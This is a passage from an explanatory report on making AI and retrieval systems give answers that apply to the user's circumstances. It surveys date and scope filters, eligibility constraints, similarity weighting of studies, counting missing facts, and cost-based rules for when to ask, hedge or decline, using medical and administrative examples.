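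A patient's record may be complete even though nobody has studied patients like them. In medicine this problem is called the "inference gap", the distance between what doctors know when they treat a patient and the evidence they need for the decision. Walter Stewart hoped to narrow it with electronic health records, according to a National Academies Press volume. The gap is a separate problem from missing facts about the user, since an AI could know everything about Boyd's 79-year-old woman with five diseases and still find no trial of people like her. Li and colleagues point out that retrieval works only if the collection has good data for the patient's circumstances. Such data are especially scarce for marginalised groups, poorer regions and speakers of less common languages.

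Stewart suggested that records could supply some of the missing evidence as well as the facts about the patient. The records of thousands of older women with the same diseases would show how they fared on different drugs. But their doctors had reasons for choosing those drugs, so women on one drug may have been healthier from the start than women on another. Records can narrow the inference gap, though they rarely support a conclusion about a treatment as firmly as a randomised trial does.

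## Checking a source against the case before answering

If a system has information that a woman is thirty weeks pregnant, it can check whether she meets a leaflet's conditions for a dose before quoting that dose. The conditions must be in a form that a program can test. Medical software had two early versions of this approach.

An infobutton is a link beside an item in an electronic health record, such as a drug or a test result. When a doctor clicks it, the software sends a request to an outside reference source. HL7, an organisation that sets data standards for health care, standardised these requests. They can include the item, the patient's age and sex, and the doctor's current task. A click beside a drug in a 70-year-old's record can therefore open the advice for older people. But the publisher of the reference source chooses how to use this context, and a source with only one page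 on the drug will return that page for everyone.

FHIR, a later HL7 standard, attaches the condition to the advice. Guideline writers can use it to publish recommendations as computer-readable plans, in which an action may have an "applicability" condition. For spironolactone, the condition might be "the latest potassium result is 5.0 mEq/L or lower". Software checks the condition against the patient's record and proposes the action only if it is true, which is almost exactly the "if C then A" of the earlier notation. However, someone has to write each condition in code, and most guidance exists only as prose. Recent proposals use language models to extract the conditions from that prose.

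### Filtering by date, place and applicant

A simpler alternative is to retrieve more documents and have the model select the one that applies. Bergamaschi and colleagues tried this with their medical monographs. Raising the limit from five monographs to nine increased the average number retrieved from 3.84 to 6.22. Beyond a limit of three, the system found the right monograph more often, but the competing monographs retrieved with it largely offset the benefit.

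Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe a system that removes the competitors first. DeepKnown answers questions about Chinese administrative documents, such as subsidy rules and fee schedules. Its users include staff at public service counters, who may have to tell a firm on the spot whether it qualifies for a subsidy. The collection has about 73,000 documents from national, provincial and municipal bodies, and many of them differ only in date, city or class of applicant. The system works as follows:

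1. When a document arrives, a model extracts its issuer, number, type and dates, and people review the results.
2. The system records the places, periods and people the document covers. It splits the text at its articles, so that a passage doesn't straddle two articles with different dates.
3. It links the document to any that it replaces or amends. These links form the version lineage.
4. When someone asks a question, the system excludes documents that are out of force or out of scope, then ranks the rest.
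5. If too little is left, it relaxes the filters one at a time, in a fixed order.
6. It tests whether the remaining passages satisfy the date and scope of the question. If they do, the language model writes an answer from them. If not, the system declines and states what is missing.

A simpler design would use the date and city only to raise or lower a document's ranking. Wang and colleagues rejected it because a document for the wrong city could still rank high if its wording closely matched the question. They also considered writing each document's lineage into its text, as in "superseded by X". But a replacement usually arrives years later, so the system would have to reprocess the old passages each time. With stored links, it only has to update one link.

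Wang and colleagues compared DeepKnown with Google's Gemini File Search, a hosted service where customers upload documents and then ask questions. On 200 questions, DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Gemini File Search scored 88.1, a difference of 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 13.8).

The researchers sell DeepKnown and produced the questions. The two systems differed in their language models, indexes and answer templates as well as in filtering, and nobody ran DeepKnown with its filters off. Eight of the Google service's answers automatically scored zero, six because they were empty and two because they cited nothing. Those zeros account for up to 4.0 of the 9.6 points and may be unrelated to applicability.

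Seven more of its answers cited documents but were wrong. The service gave county figures when asked for a prefecture's 2017 housing targets. When asked what Shenzhen's Longhua District pays a new resident with a doctorate from a leading university, it said 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000. The housing answer looks like an error of scope. The allowance answer could be too, but without a record of the passages behind each answer, we can't tell how many of the seven errors a filter would have prevented. The German statute experiment is better evidence for filtering, because accuracy fell there when the researchers removed the date filter from the same system.

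The test also provides little evidence about declining to answer, because every question had at least one applicable document. On thirteen questions that the documents could answer only in part, DeepKnown earned full marks for eleven and the Google service for six.

### A wrong date in the database

Suppose a city's subsidy notice took effect in March 2024, replacing one from 2019, and the extraction step records the year as 2042. The filter excludes the right notice from every question asked today, however well it matches. If the date only affected ranking, the notice would drop down the list but might still reach the model. Wang and colleagues accept this drawback of hard filters.

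Small error rates add up when a system filters on several fields. If it filters on five fields, each correct 99% of the time, and any error excludes the document, it keeps the right document about 95% of the time (0.99⁵), assuming the errors are independent. DeepKnown's high score suggests that it loses fewer than about 5% of the right documents, but Wang and colleagues do not report the extraction error rate.

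DeepKnown has some protection against wrongly excluding documents, because it uses a field to exclude them only when it is confident of the field's value. Otherwise, the field only affects the ranking. This helps when a scan is blurred, but not when the system misreads a value with high confidence. Relaxing the date filter would bring the notice back, along with expired notices that the filter had rightly removed.

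The system also relaxes its filters only when it has too little evidence. If it has correctly linked the two notices, it excludes the 2019 one as superseded, has no evidence left, and either relaxes a filter or declines to answer. If the link is also missing, the system treats the 2019 notice as current, counts it as enough evidence, and gives a wrong answer with a real citation. This error is less likely with the French version-aware retriever because the state publishes the dates of each version.

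### Turning eligibility criteria into constraints

Each clinical trial has its own entry criteria, and a search by similarity tends to return trials that concern a patient's disease but would not admit her. A few database fields can't hold a criterion such as "type 2 diabetes diagnosed in the past five years, with good blood sugar control". *SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system designed for such criteria, which helps patients find trials they could join.

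SATIR uses a language model to translate the criteria into logic. The model first turns exclusions into requirements, so "no pregnant women" becomes "the patient is not pregnant". It makes each "and" and "or" explicit and splits the text into separate statements. It then links the medical terms to SNOMED CT, a catalogue of more than 350,000 medical concepts, so that two names for one disease will match. Finally, it writes each statement as a constraint with a variable, a comparison and a value. A typical trial needs around 360 lines of code, but a very simple one might become:

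(type 2 diabetes within 5 years = true) AND (haemoglobin A1c < 7.0) AND (pregnant = false) AND (adequate social support = true)

The system translates the patient's record in a similar way. Someone diagnosed with type 2 diabetes three years ago who now has a haemoglobin A1c of 6.8 meets the first two constraints. SNOMED CT arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so a patient with acute appendicitis automatically meets a requirement for appendicitis.

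"Adequate social support" has no suitable concept in the catalogue, so the search ignores that requirement. This can let in trials that the patient can't join, but it won't exclude any that she can. A language model can then check the full text of the shortlisted trials. Zhou and colleagues prove that the search never loses a match that satisfies the translated constraints, but their proof doesn't cover mistakes in the translation.

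SATIR handles gaps in a patient's record by assuming that the record contains every important fact. When a fact is missing, a language model estimates whether it is important enough that a doctor would have written it down. If so, the system treats the missing fact as a "no". This is sensible for a ruptured appendix, which no doctor would leave out, but less safe for an early pregnancy.

Zhou and colleagues tested SATIR on 59 invented patients and 3,621 real trials. When the aim was to treat the patient's main complaint, SATIR returned an average of 36 trials per patient, of which 3.25 were both relevant and open to the patient. The best competing system, TrialGPT, found 2.17 in a list of the same length. Over 90% of the trials SATIR returned were still either irrelevant or closed to the patient, so its output is a shortlist that needs further checking.

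GPT-5 made those judgements. Two clinicians reviewed 27 of them; one accepted 25 and the other 24. Results against human labels were mixed. On a second collection, SATIR found 45% of the suitable trials, while the best competing method found 16%. On the first collection's original labels, SATIR found 42% and the best competing method 50%, though those labels are incomplete and were not made for this task. Of the 57 clear misses analysed, 27 came from mistranslating the patient's record or the trial's criteria. Constraints are therefore vulnerable to the same kind of extraction error as date filters.

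Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, apply a similar method to medical advice. Their system, VerClin, translates each guideline into triggers and exclusions, then assigns each trigger and exclusion one of four values for the patient: supported, contradicted, both or unknown. "Both" means the evidence conflicts, as when one note lists an allergy and another rules it out. A supported exclusion blocks the guideline, but an unknown one does not.

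Under this rule, the pregnant woman who doesn't mention her pregnancy still gets the adult dose of ibuprofen, because "adult with back pain" is supported and "pregnant" is unknown. Blocking advice whenever an exclusion is unknown would be no better, since hardly anyone who asks about ibuprofen mentions all eight circumstances on the NHS page.

VerClin scored 50.4 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, compared with 45.7 for ordinary RAG using the same guidelines. It also did better on a second test and tied on a third. The researchers took the guidelines from benchmark grading criteria and used failures on the test sets to correct their translations of them. As they acknowledge, the scores therefore do not show how VerClin would do on new cases.

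VerClin also doesn't check that the final answer includes the accepted guidance; it only instructs the model writing the answer to include it. In experiments like the Android licence one, a different team, Fan and colleagues, found that an applicability check cut the misuse of rules from 70.8% to 52.7% when its verdicts did not constrain the answer, and to 16.4% when the model was told to use only the rules that had passed.

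### Rewriting the question

Another approach changes the question instead of the document. Doctors who search for evidence often divide a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *PICOs-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) automates this for patients' questions. A model identifies the branch of medicine, rewrites the patient's message in professional language and extracts the PICO elements, which the system then uses to search. The patient's age and diagnosis make up more of the search because most of the surrounding text is gone.

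Sun and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from Chinese medical forums, measuring how often the model's answer agreed with the one the patient had chosen as best. With Baichuan2-13B, an old and fairly small model, agreement rose from 78.6% with neither step to 84.8% with both. Either step alone gave lower agreement than neither. Extracting the PICO elements without first rewriting the question gave 64.6%, and rewriting without extracting gave 70.4%. The researchers attribute the lower score for rewriting alone to irrelevant text that the rewriting adds.

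PICO rewriting improves the search, but it does not check whether the results fit the patient. For a question about a four-year-old with a stuffy nose, the original search returned the case of a 69-year-old man with heart disease. The rewritten search returned advice on sinusitis, which was closer, and the case of a 15-year-old with a mass in his nose. The search text included "aged four", but no step compared the child's age with the age of the patient in the retrieved case. The population extracted from the question would be more useful if it were also compared with the population in each source, through a filter or a set of constraints.

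### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Filters and constraints both depend on someone having stated the condition. In Pinecone's toaster example, a customer may be covered by the standard warranty or by a programme with different terms. A flag in the company's customer database, set when the customer enrolled, determines which terms apply. The documents describe both sets of terms but don't mention the flag. SATIR's method could translate both documents perfectly and still produce no constraint that distinguishes the two groups, and a system like DeepKnown would have no field to filter on.

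Pinecone proposes to give each piece of knowledge a "compatibility envelope", the set of conditions under which an answer applies to a case. The conditions would be stated explicitly in a machine-readable form, and the system could not use a document whose envelope didn't fit the case, however relevant the document was. This is a reasonable description of what a filter needs, but Pinecone reports no experiment. Storing conditions separately also doesn't reveal which ones are missing, so an employee who knows about a missing condition has to add it.

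That is feasible in a company, where somebody designed the flag, but much harder in medicine. No employee could supply the missing conditions for Boyd's 79-year-old patient, because nobody has established when her other diseases should change a guideline's advice.

### Weighting studies by similarity

A patient can resemble the participants in a study to a greater or lesser degree, so some systems give each study a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. Zhao, Gu and Fang (2026), in *Brain AI Scientist*, describe a system that suggests treatments for psychiatric patients from brain scans, clinical records and published research. It first ranks studies by quality, then gives each of the best ones, *j*, a demographic matching weight:

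*L*ⱼ = Π *f*ᵥ(*x*ᵥ) × Π *p*_b

For each numerical characteristic *v*, such as age or IQ, the system takes a normal curve with the study's mean and standard deviation and calculates its height, *f*ᵥ, at the patient's value, *x*ᵥ. For each categorical characteristic *b*, such as sex, it uses *p*_b, which is roughly the share of participants in the patient's category. It then multiplies all these numbers together.

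For a ten-year-old boy, a study whose participants have a mean age of 12 and a standard deviation of 3 has an age factor of 0.106. A study of adults with a mean age of 30 and a standard deviation of 5 has an age factor of 0.000027. Age alone therefore makes the first study count about 4,000 times as much as the second.

Multiplying the factors can also give more weight to studies that report less about their participants. If the boy has an IQ of 127 and the first study's participants average 105 with a standard deviation of 15, the IQ factor is 0.009. If the study left out IQ and the system skipped that factor, the study's weight would rise about a hundredfold, although its participants would be the same.

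EligMeta, which Zhao, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis*, developed for meta-analyses, compares entry criteria instead. The user picks a target trial whose patients resemble the people of interest. A language model writes rules that penalise other trials for differing from it, with up to one point for each difference, and a program adds up each trial's penalties. The total penalty *p*ᵢ of trial *i* becomes a weight *w*ᵢ in three steps:

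*f*ᵢ = (e^(−γ*p*ᵢ) − e^(−γ*P*)) / (1 − e^(−γ*P*))

*S*ᵢ = *B* + (100 − *B*) × *f*ᵢ

*w*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ / (sum of all the *S* values)

*P* is the largest penalty among the trials, γ controls how quickly a trial loses influence as its penalty grows, and *B* is a minimum that keeps even the worst-matching trial in the analysis.

The researchers' example pools four trials of the cancer drug olaparib to estimate how much it increases vomiting. The target is a trial in pancreatic cancer, with a penalty of 0. The other three, all in ovarian cancer, have penalties of 1.8, 2.8 and 2.8. The stated settings are γ = 0.5 and *B* = 20. For the trial with a penalty of 1.8:

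*f* = (e^(−0.9) − e^(−1.4)) / (1 − e^(−1.4)) = (0.407 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.212

*S* = 20 + 80 × 0.212 = 37

*w* = 37 / (100 + 37 + 20 + 20) = 0.21

The same steps give the pancreatic trial a weight of 0.57 and the remaining two 0.11 each. The published weights, 0.52 and 0.13, fit a minimum of 25 rather than the stated 20.

These weights multiply the ones a conventional meta-analysis would use. The pancreatic trial's share of the result rises from 13.6% to 34.6%, and the pooled risk ratio for vomiting with olaparib falls from 2.18 to 1.97, or from slightly more than double the risk to slightly less than double.

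The published confidence interval also narrows, from 1.71–2.79 to 1.76–2.20. This is implausible because the new estimate gives more weight to the smallest of the four trials. Recalculating the interval from the trials' event counts and the published weights gives about 1.46–2.63.

EligMeta seems to have made an extraction error and penalised the wrong trial. Its heaviest penalty, 0.9, is for requiring several earlier courses of platinum chemotherapy. The trial with a total penalty of 1.8 required at least two such courses, but no combination of the five possible penalties that includes 0.9 adds up to 1.8. One of the trials with a total of 2.8 enrolled newly diagnosed women after their first course, yet 2.8 is impossible without the 0.9. Here the mistake hardly changes the pooled result, since all three ovarian trials have low weights anyway. Readers can find such an error because EligMeta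 lists its rules and scores.

### Similarity that doesn't matter

Neither weight depends on whether a difference changes the treatment's effect. If age doesn't change the effect, a study of adults may be just as informative about the ten-year-old as a study of children, and dividing its weight by 4,000 discards good evidence. The formula may also omit differences that do matter. Suppose a doctor is thinking of prescribing spironolactone to a 75-year-old woman with weak kidneys. A demographic weight would favour a trial of 75-year-olds with healthy kidneys over a trial of 65-year-olds with kidneys like hers, although the second is the better guide to her risk of dangerous potassium levels.

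Zhao, Gu and Fang compared their whole system with GPT-3.5 on 17 people with autism. Their system scored higher, but we can't tell from that comparison whether the matching weight helped.

EligMeta can be more specific, because its rules may cover kidney function or anything else in the entry criteria. But a language model sets the size of each penalty by rating how important the difference is, without estimating how much the treatment's effect varies with it. Zhao, Zhang and Xu prove that their weighted estimate is unbiased in large samples if the true risk ratio is the same in every trial. In that case, though, the conventional estimate is unbiased too, and the new weights only make the result less precise. If the true ratio varies between trials, the weights help only when the penalised differences are the ones that change it.

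The olaparib trials can't show whether the drug's effect on vomiting really differs between the cancers. In the pancreatic trial alone, the risk ratio for vomiting was 1.32, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.74. That range includes both pooled estimates, so the trial's lower ratio could be due to chance. Platinum chemotherapy and the type of cancer may have little effect on whether a drug makes someone vomit. The dose or an anti-sickness medicine could matter more, but none of EligMeta's five rules covers either.

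## Asking, answering conditionally or declining

Filters, constraints and weights depend on what the system has been told about the user. When a fact is missing, VerClin assumes the exclusion does not apply. Assuming that it does would block almost all advice. A system that can talk to its user can instead ask for the fact, give advice for each possible case, assume the usual case and state that assumption, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on whether the missing fact could change the answer, how likely that is and how much harm a mistake would do.

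### Counting the missing facts

The measure *k*, the smallest number of further facts certain to settle an answer, belongs to a formal account by Huang and colleagues. It describes a question by four components:

- the variables, which are the facts that might matter, each with its possible values
- the constraints, which are rules about how the variables depend on one another
- the facts already known
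- the target, which is the variable whose value is the answer

Ω is the set of states still possible, meaning all combinations of values that fit the constraints and the known facts. If every state in Ω gives the same answer, the system has enough information. Otherwise it needs a sufficient set, a group of unknown facts that would settle the answer whatever their values. The smallest sufficient set has *k* members.

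Take a decision tree for ibuprofen that has only two conditions. Before the system asks anything, Ω contains four states:

| Pregnant | Past stomach ulcer | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Avoid it unless a doctor recommends it |
| Yes | No | Avoid it unless a doctor recommends it |
| No | Yes | Ask a pharmacist first |
| No | No | Take the adult dose |

If the system learns only that the user is not pregnant, or learns only about the ulcer, two answers remain. Both facts together determine the answer, so *k* is 2. If the user mentions being 75, a constraint linking age to pregnancy removes the first two rows, and *k* falls to 1. The order of the questions also matters, because a system that asks about pregnancy first can stop if the answer is yes, but after asking about the ulcer it needs a second question whatever the answer. A tree with all eight circumstances on the NHS page would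 have a *k* of 8, because the adult dose is right only if none of them applies.

Huang and colleagues based MT-InfoSeek on this account. The test has 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Outside mathematics, problems generally come in two or more versions with the same opening information but different answers, so a model can't succeed by always guessing the most likely answer.

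In one part of the test, models estimated how many facts a logic problem left out. They almost never answered "none", so they could tell that something was missing. But GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.5% on problems with one missing fact to 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models on average underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

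In another part, the models requested facts one at a time and chose when to answer. The table shows how often four of them collected enough facts to solve a logic problem, and how often they kept requesting more after that.

| Model | Enough facts, *k* = 1 | Enough facts, *k* = 2 | Enough facts, *k* = 3 | Asked more than necessary, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
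| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 23.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash often stopped asking questions too early. It had enough facts for only 40.5% of the hardest problems but answered 67.5% of them correctly. These problems have two possible answers, so guessing on the rest would have brought its score to about 70%. GPT-5 usually kept asking questions after it had enough facts to answer.

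An outside check can partly correct a model's tendency to stop asking questions too early. When the researchers rejected any answer given before *k* questions, Qwen3-30B collected enough facts in 53.2% of the hardest logic problems, up from 27.5%. GPT-5-mini improved by only three percentage points, which could be chance. A real system could use this check only if someone had already written out the conditions needed to determine *k*.

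Performance held up on some types of problem. GPT-5-mini collected everything it needed in more than 99% of the school mathematics problems, even with four facts missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91% of one set of gene regulation problems with four facts missing, but in 38% of logic problems with three missing. These models are well behind today's best, so the variation across problem types is probably more informative than any single score.

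The medical problems came from 59 diagnostic algorithms. In the one for pelvic pain, for example, how long the pain has lasted determines which examination comes next. When ten irrelevant facts were also available, GPT-5 reached the right recommendation in 74.5% of cases with one missing fact and 65.6% of cases with four. Models did better when they asked questions in the algorithm's order, even among conversations in which they eventually collected every necessary fact. Models given all the algorithms to read were substantially more accurate but still made many errors. A RAG system that retrieves the right guideline may therefore still ask the user the wrong questions.

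### When missing facts no longer matter

A system that waits for every relevant fact will ask too many questions, because a few facts are sometimes enough. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can identify when they have enough. They used medical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

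To test whether the result is settled, calculate the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts allow, *S*min and *S*max, and compare them with the threshold θ:

- if *S*min ≥ θ, the patient is at high risk
- if *S*max < θ, the patient is not
- otherwise, the missing facts could still change the result

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points. Three facts are missing, but they can only raise the total, so the result is settled. A second patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and the record omits age and any history of stroke. This patient's total could be anything from 1 to 4, so the result is not settled, even though the system has three facts about this patient and only two about the first.

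Watanabe and colleagues built 120 pairs of cases from fifteen such scores. Each pair had one settled and one unsettled case, with the same number of facts missing from each, and the model had to pick the settled one. The researchers then added either a relevant fact or some irrelevant text to one of the cases, without changing which was settled. This brought the total to 1,080 pairs, including the originals. The table shows error rates when the models reasoned at length before answering.

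| Model | Original pairs | Relevant fact added to the unsettled case | Irrelevant text added to the unsettled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0% | 24.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 20.0% | 29.2% | 19.2% |

Without the reasoning, the models picked the wrong case in 34% to 43% of the original pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reasoning helped a lot, but every model still treated unsettled cases as settled more often when given one more relevant fact. The researchers call this factor coverage bias. GPT-5.5's errors rose from two to six, which could be chance.

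The bias could matter for systems that read health records, since a record full of relevant facts may still lack the decisive one. Watanabe and colleagues did not test records or conversations, and their prompt did not explain how to make the judgement. For a score like CHADS₂, there is little reason to leave the judgement to a language model, because an ordinary program can calculate *S*min and *S*max exactly. The evidence test in DeepKnown, the Chinese system for administrative documents, also determines whether the system answers, but it checks the date and scope of the passages.

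### Choosing the next question

Once a system has established that something important is missing, it has to choose what to ask. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, gave this choice to a program that uses a knowledge graph, a database of linked concepts. For diagnosis, the graph links diseases to their symptoms, and the system works as follows:

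1. It finds up to eight diagnoses linked to the symptoms that the patient has mentioned, and gives each the same weight.
2. For every other symptom linked to those diagnoses, it calculates how much a yes-or-no answer would be expected to reduce the uncertainty.
3. It asks about the symptom with the largest expected reduction and removes the diagnoses that conflict with the answer.
4. It repeats this until one diagnosis is left, no question would help or it has asked five questions.
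5. It then passes on a single diagnosis, a family of related diagnoses or a decision to abstain. A language model writes the final answer.

The program measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally weighted diagnoses have an uncertainty of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a symptom is linked to four of them, either answer leaves four diagnoses, or 2 bits, so asking about it gains 1 bit. Asking about a symptom linked to only one of the eight gains about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no, which rules out only one diagnosis.

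Abbasian and colleagues tested the system on 1,034 cases from 451 synthetic patients, hiding about half of the symptoms. Five language models that answered from the incomplete description, or from a rephrased version of it, named the exact diagnosis first in 0.6% to 11.0% of cases. With the system's questions, they did so in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases. The system abstained in 35 cases, which are counted as errors in these figures.

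The questions may not account for most of that gain. Someone who answered "viral sinusitis" every time would have been right in 29% of cases, so the low scores without questions probably reflect failures to match the exact wording as much as poor medical judgement. Accuracy in naming the broad category of disease rose much less, from 75–84% to about 90%. The final model also received evidence from the graph, including a list of the remaining diagnoses, and the researchers did not separate the effect of that list from that of the answers to the questions.

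The paper's second test asked whether a food was safe for someone whose health condition the system had to discover. Across 487 questions, the system was 0.8 to 10.5 points more accurate than direct prompting. However, according to the paper's methods section, the direct prompts included the patient's condition, so the comparison can't show how much asking helps when a question omits it. The results do suggest that the system identified the condition well enough to perform at least as well as models given it from the start.

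The simulated patients answered every question correctly, but real patients won't. The system also drops a diagnosis whenever the patient lacks a symptom linked to it, although people with a disease often lack one of its typical symptoms. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated legal consultations, concludes that tests overestimate models when all the clients are cooperative and volunteer plenty of information.

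The question that reduces uncertainty the most is not always the best one to ask. A question that separates four mild infections from four others provides a full bit of information. One that would reveal a rare emergency provides about half a bit, but may be far more valuable to the patient.

### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a rule that takes the stakes into account: ask when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of the question. If *p* is the chance that the applicability condition fails, *L* the loss from following the advice in that case and *c* the cost of asking, the system should ask when

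*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the condition fails, a loss of 100 if it does and a question cost of 1, all in the same arbitrary units. Asking avoids an expected loss of 5 at a cost of 1, so the system should ask. Changing the numbers can reverse the decision:

| Chance the condition fails | Loss if it does | Cost of asking | Expected loss avoided | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
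| 5% | 100 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 5% | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 5% | 100 | 8 | 5 | No |

The calculation assumes that the user answers correctly and that the answer lets the system avoid the whole loss. If only 60% of the people at risk know the answer, asking avoids a loss of 3, which is still more than the loss of 1 it causes. If the truth would not change the advice, as with the 80-year-old with heart failure, asking has no benefit, however uncertain the fact.

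Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a general version for AI agents in *Value of Information*. They define a question's value as the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts if no question's value does. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of human communication, uses a similar account based on expected regret.

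The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, such as 90%. Unless somebody adjusts the threshold for each task, it gives a wrong guess in a game the same weight as a missed disease. Dong and colleagues compared the methods on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the rule relies on the model's own probabilities, so it will undervalue questions if those probabilities understate how much information is missing.

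Their method also considers only one question at a time, which can fail when *k* is greater than 1. Suppose a drug causes a loss of 100 only in people with both of two conditions, each of which has an independent 20% chance, and that withholding the drug causes a loss of 25. Giving it without asking has an expected loss of 4. If the patient turns out to have one of the conditions, the expected loss rises to 20, which is still less than 25, so the advice stays the same and each question appears worthless on its own. But if each question adds a loss of 1, asking the first, and then the second only if the answer is yes, adds an average loss of 1.2 and avoids an expected loss of 3.

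### Answering without the fact

Sometimes the user can't supply the fact, or has already left. The system then has to answer without it, and for the ibuprofen question it could respond in three ways:

- **Conditional answer:** "If you are pregnant, avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor recommends it. If not, you can take one or two tablets up to three times a day."
- **Stated assumption:** "Assuming that you are not pregnant, you can take one or two tablets up to three times a day."
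- **Refusal:** "I can't recommend a dose without knowing more about your health. Please ask a pharmacist."

We can use the same arithmetic to compare asking, answering conditionally and declining. We keep the 5% chance and the loss of 100, and suppose that good advice is worth 10 to each person it fits. Reading a condition is a loss of 0.3 for everyone, and it prevents the loss of 100 only for people who notice that the condition concerns them.

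| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Give the dose with no condition | 5.0 |
| Ask first | 1.0 |
| State the condition, and 90% of those it concerns notice | 0.8 |
| State the condition, and 50% of those it concerns notice | 2.8 |
| Refuse | 9.5 |

In this example, stating the condition is better than asking a question when at least 86% of the people it concerns will notice it. Pregnancy may well meet that standard. A condition such as SNAP's exemption for parents probably doesn't, because a parent has to find the right rule and apply it. The system can instead ask for the child's age, which is simpler for the parent, and make the comparison itself. Refusing is the worst choice here, but if the loss were 1,000, giving the dose with no condition would have an expected loss of 50, while the expected loss from refusing would still be 9.5.

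An answer that states its assumption is shorter than a conditional answer, but it gives no advice to people for whom the assumption is false. It suits cases where the assumption is true for nearly everyone and the rest can easily find help. Models often do neither. When Zhang and colleagues gave three models legal questions with essential details missing, the models predicted the verdict outright in 34% to 41% of cases. In another 20% to 32%, they gave general advice without discussing how the missing details might affect it.

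Evidence on how people read these responses is thin and mostly indirect. In the Oxford-led trial, people who received several possible diagnoses often kept the wrong ones, which gives reason to doubt that readers reliably choose the right branch of a long conditional answer. Earlier research cited in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people rely less on an answer when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". A general warning of that kind could put off both the pregnant woman and the man for whom the adult dose is right, whereas a specific condition gives each of them a way to tell whether the answer applies. None of this work measures how people respond to a refusal, and some may ask another chatbot.

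In an experiment on questions, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three answers, two of which broke a requirement.

The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault when a question had covered that part of the decision. For example, an answer could respect someone's choice of who installs the lock but miss the deadline for installing it.

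The answers were tailored to the stated preferences, so the effect may come partly from the better fit. Still, it suggests that asking about one condition and ignoring another carries a risk. A woman who has told a chatbot that she isn't pregnant may assume it has checked everything else, including her old stomach ulcer. The chatbot could reduce that risk by listing the conditions it has not checked.

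### Too many questions and caveats

An assistant that asks eight questions before giving an ibuprofen dose would soon lose its users, and one that attaches eight warnings to every answer would be almost as bad. Excessive questioning is a real problem, since GPT-5 tended to keep asking questions after it had enough information. In medicine, unnecessary questions can delay urgent care, and unnecessary tests can injure people. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for AI judges of conversations, counts it as a flaw when a chatbot hedges or refuses even though its source contains the answer. It treats a clarifying question as appropriate only when the user's question is ambiguous or underspecified.

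The expected-loss rule is consistent with much of this complaint. It rules out any question that is unlikely to change the advice or that concerns only a small loss. Under the rule, combining questions can also be better than asking them separately. Suppose each of the eight ibuprofen circumstances has a 0.5% chance of applying and a loss of 100 if it does. A question about any one of them avoids an expected loss of only 0.5, so it isn't worth asking if asking counts as a loss of 1. But a single question, "Do any of these apply to you?", avoids an expected loss of about 4 if the circumstances rarely overlap, so it is worth asking even if asking counts as a loss of 2.

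Caveats need the same restraint, because each extra one makes the others easier to miss. If a long list means that only 50% of people notice the condition that applies to them, rather than 90%, the loss in the example above rises from 0.8 to 2.8. Even a correct condition can be a burden at the wrong moment, which is why the wound-care researchers counted "Once your hands are clean" as an error.

Users differ in how much questioning they will accept. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) examines how to train assistants to work within the effort users choose to spend. In the rule, someone in a hurry has a higher *c*, which should remove minor questions first and leave those about serious harm.

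Nobody has exact values for *p*, *L* and *c*, but rough ones are often enough to decide whether to ask. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 1, asking is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds 1%, so the system should ask about pregnancy whether 3% or 6% of the people who ask about ibuprofen are pregnant.

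## How to measure whether answers apply

Most tests of RAG systems measure whether the retrieved passages are relevant, whether they support the answer, and how the answer compares with a reference answer. These tests can't show a developer whether adding a date filter or a clarifying question made more answers apply to the people asking. To test that, researchers also need facts about the user and the condition that decides the case, and they have to check that the answer changes when those facts do.

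### The Yale-led evaluation

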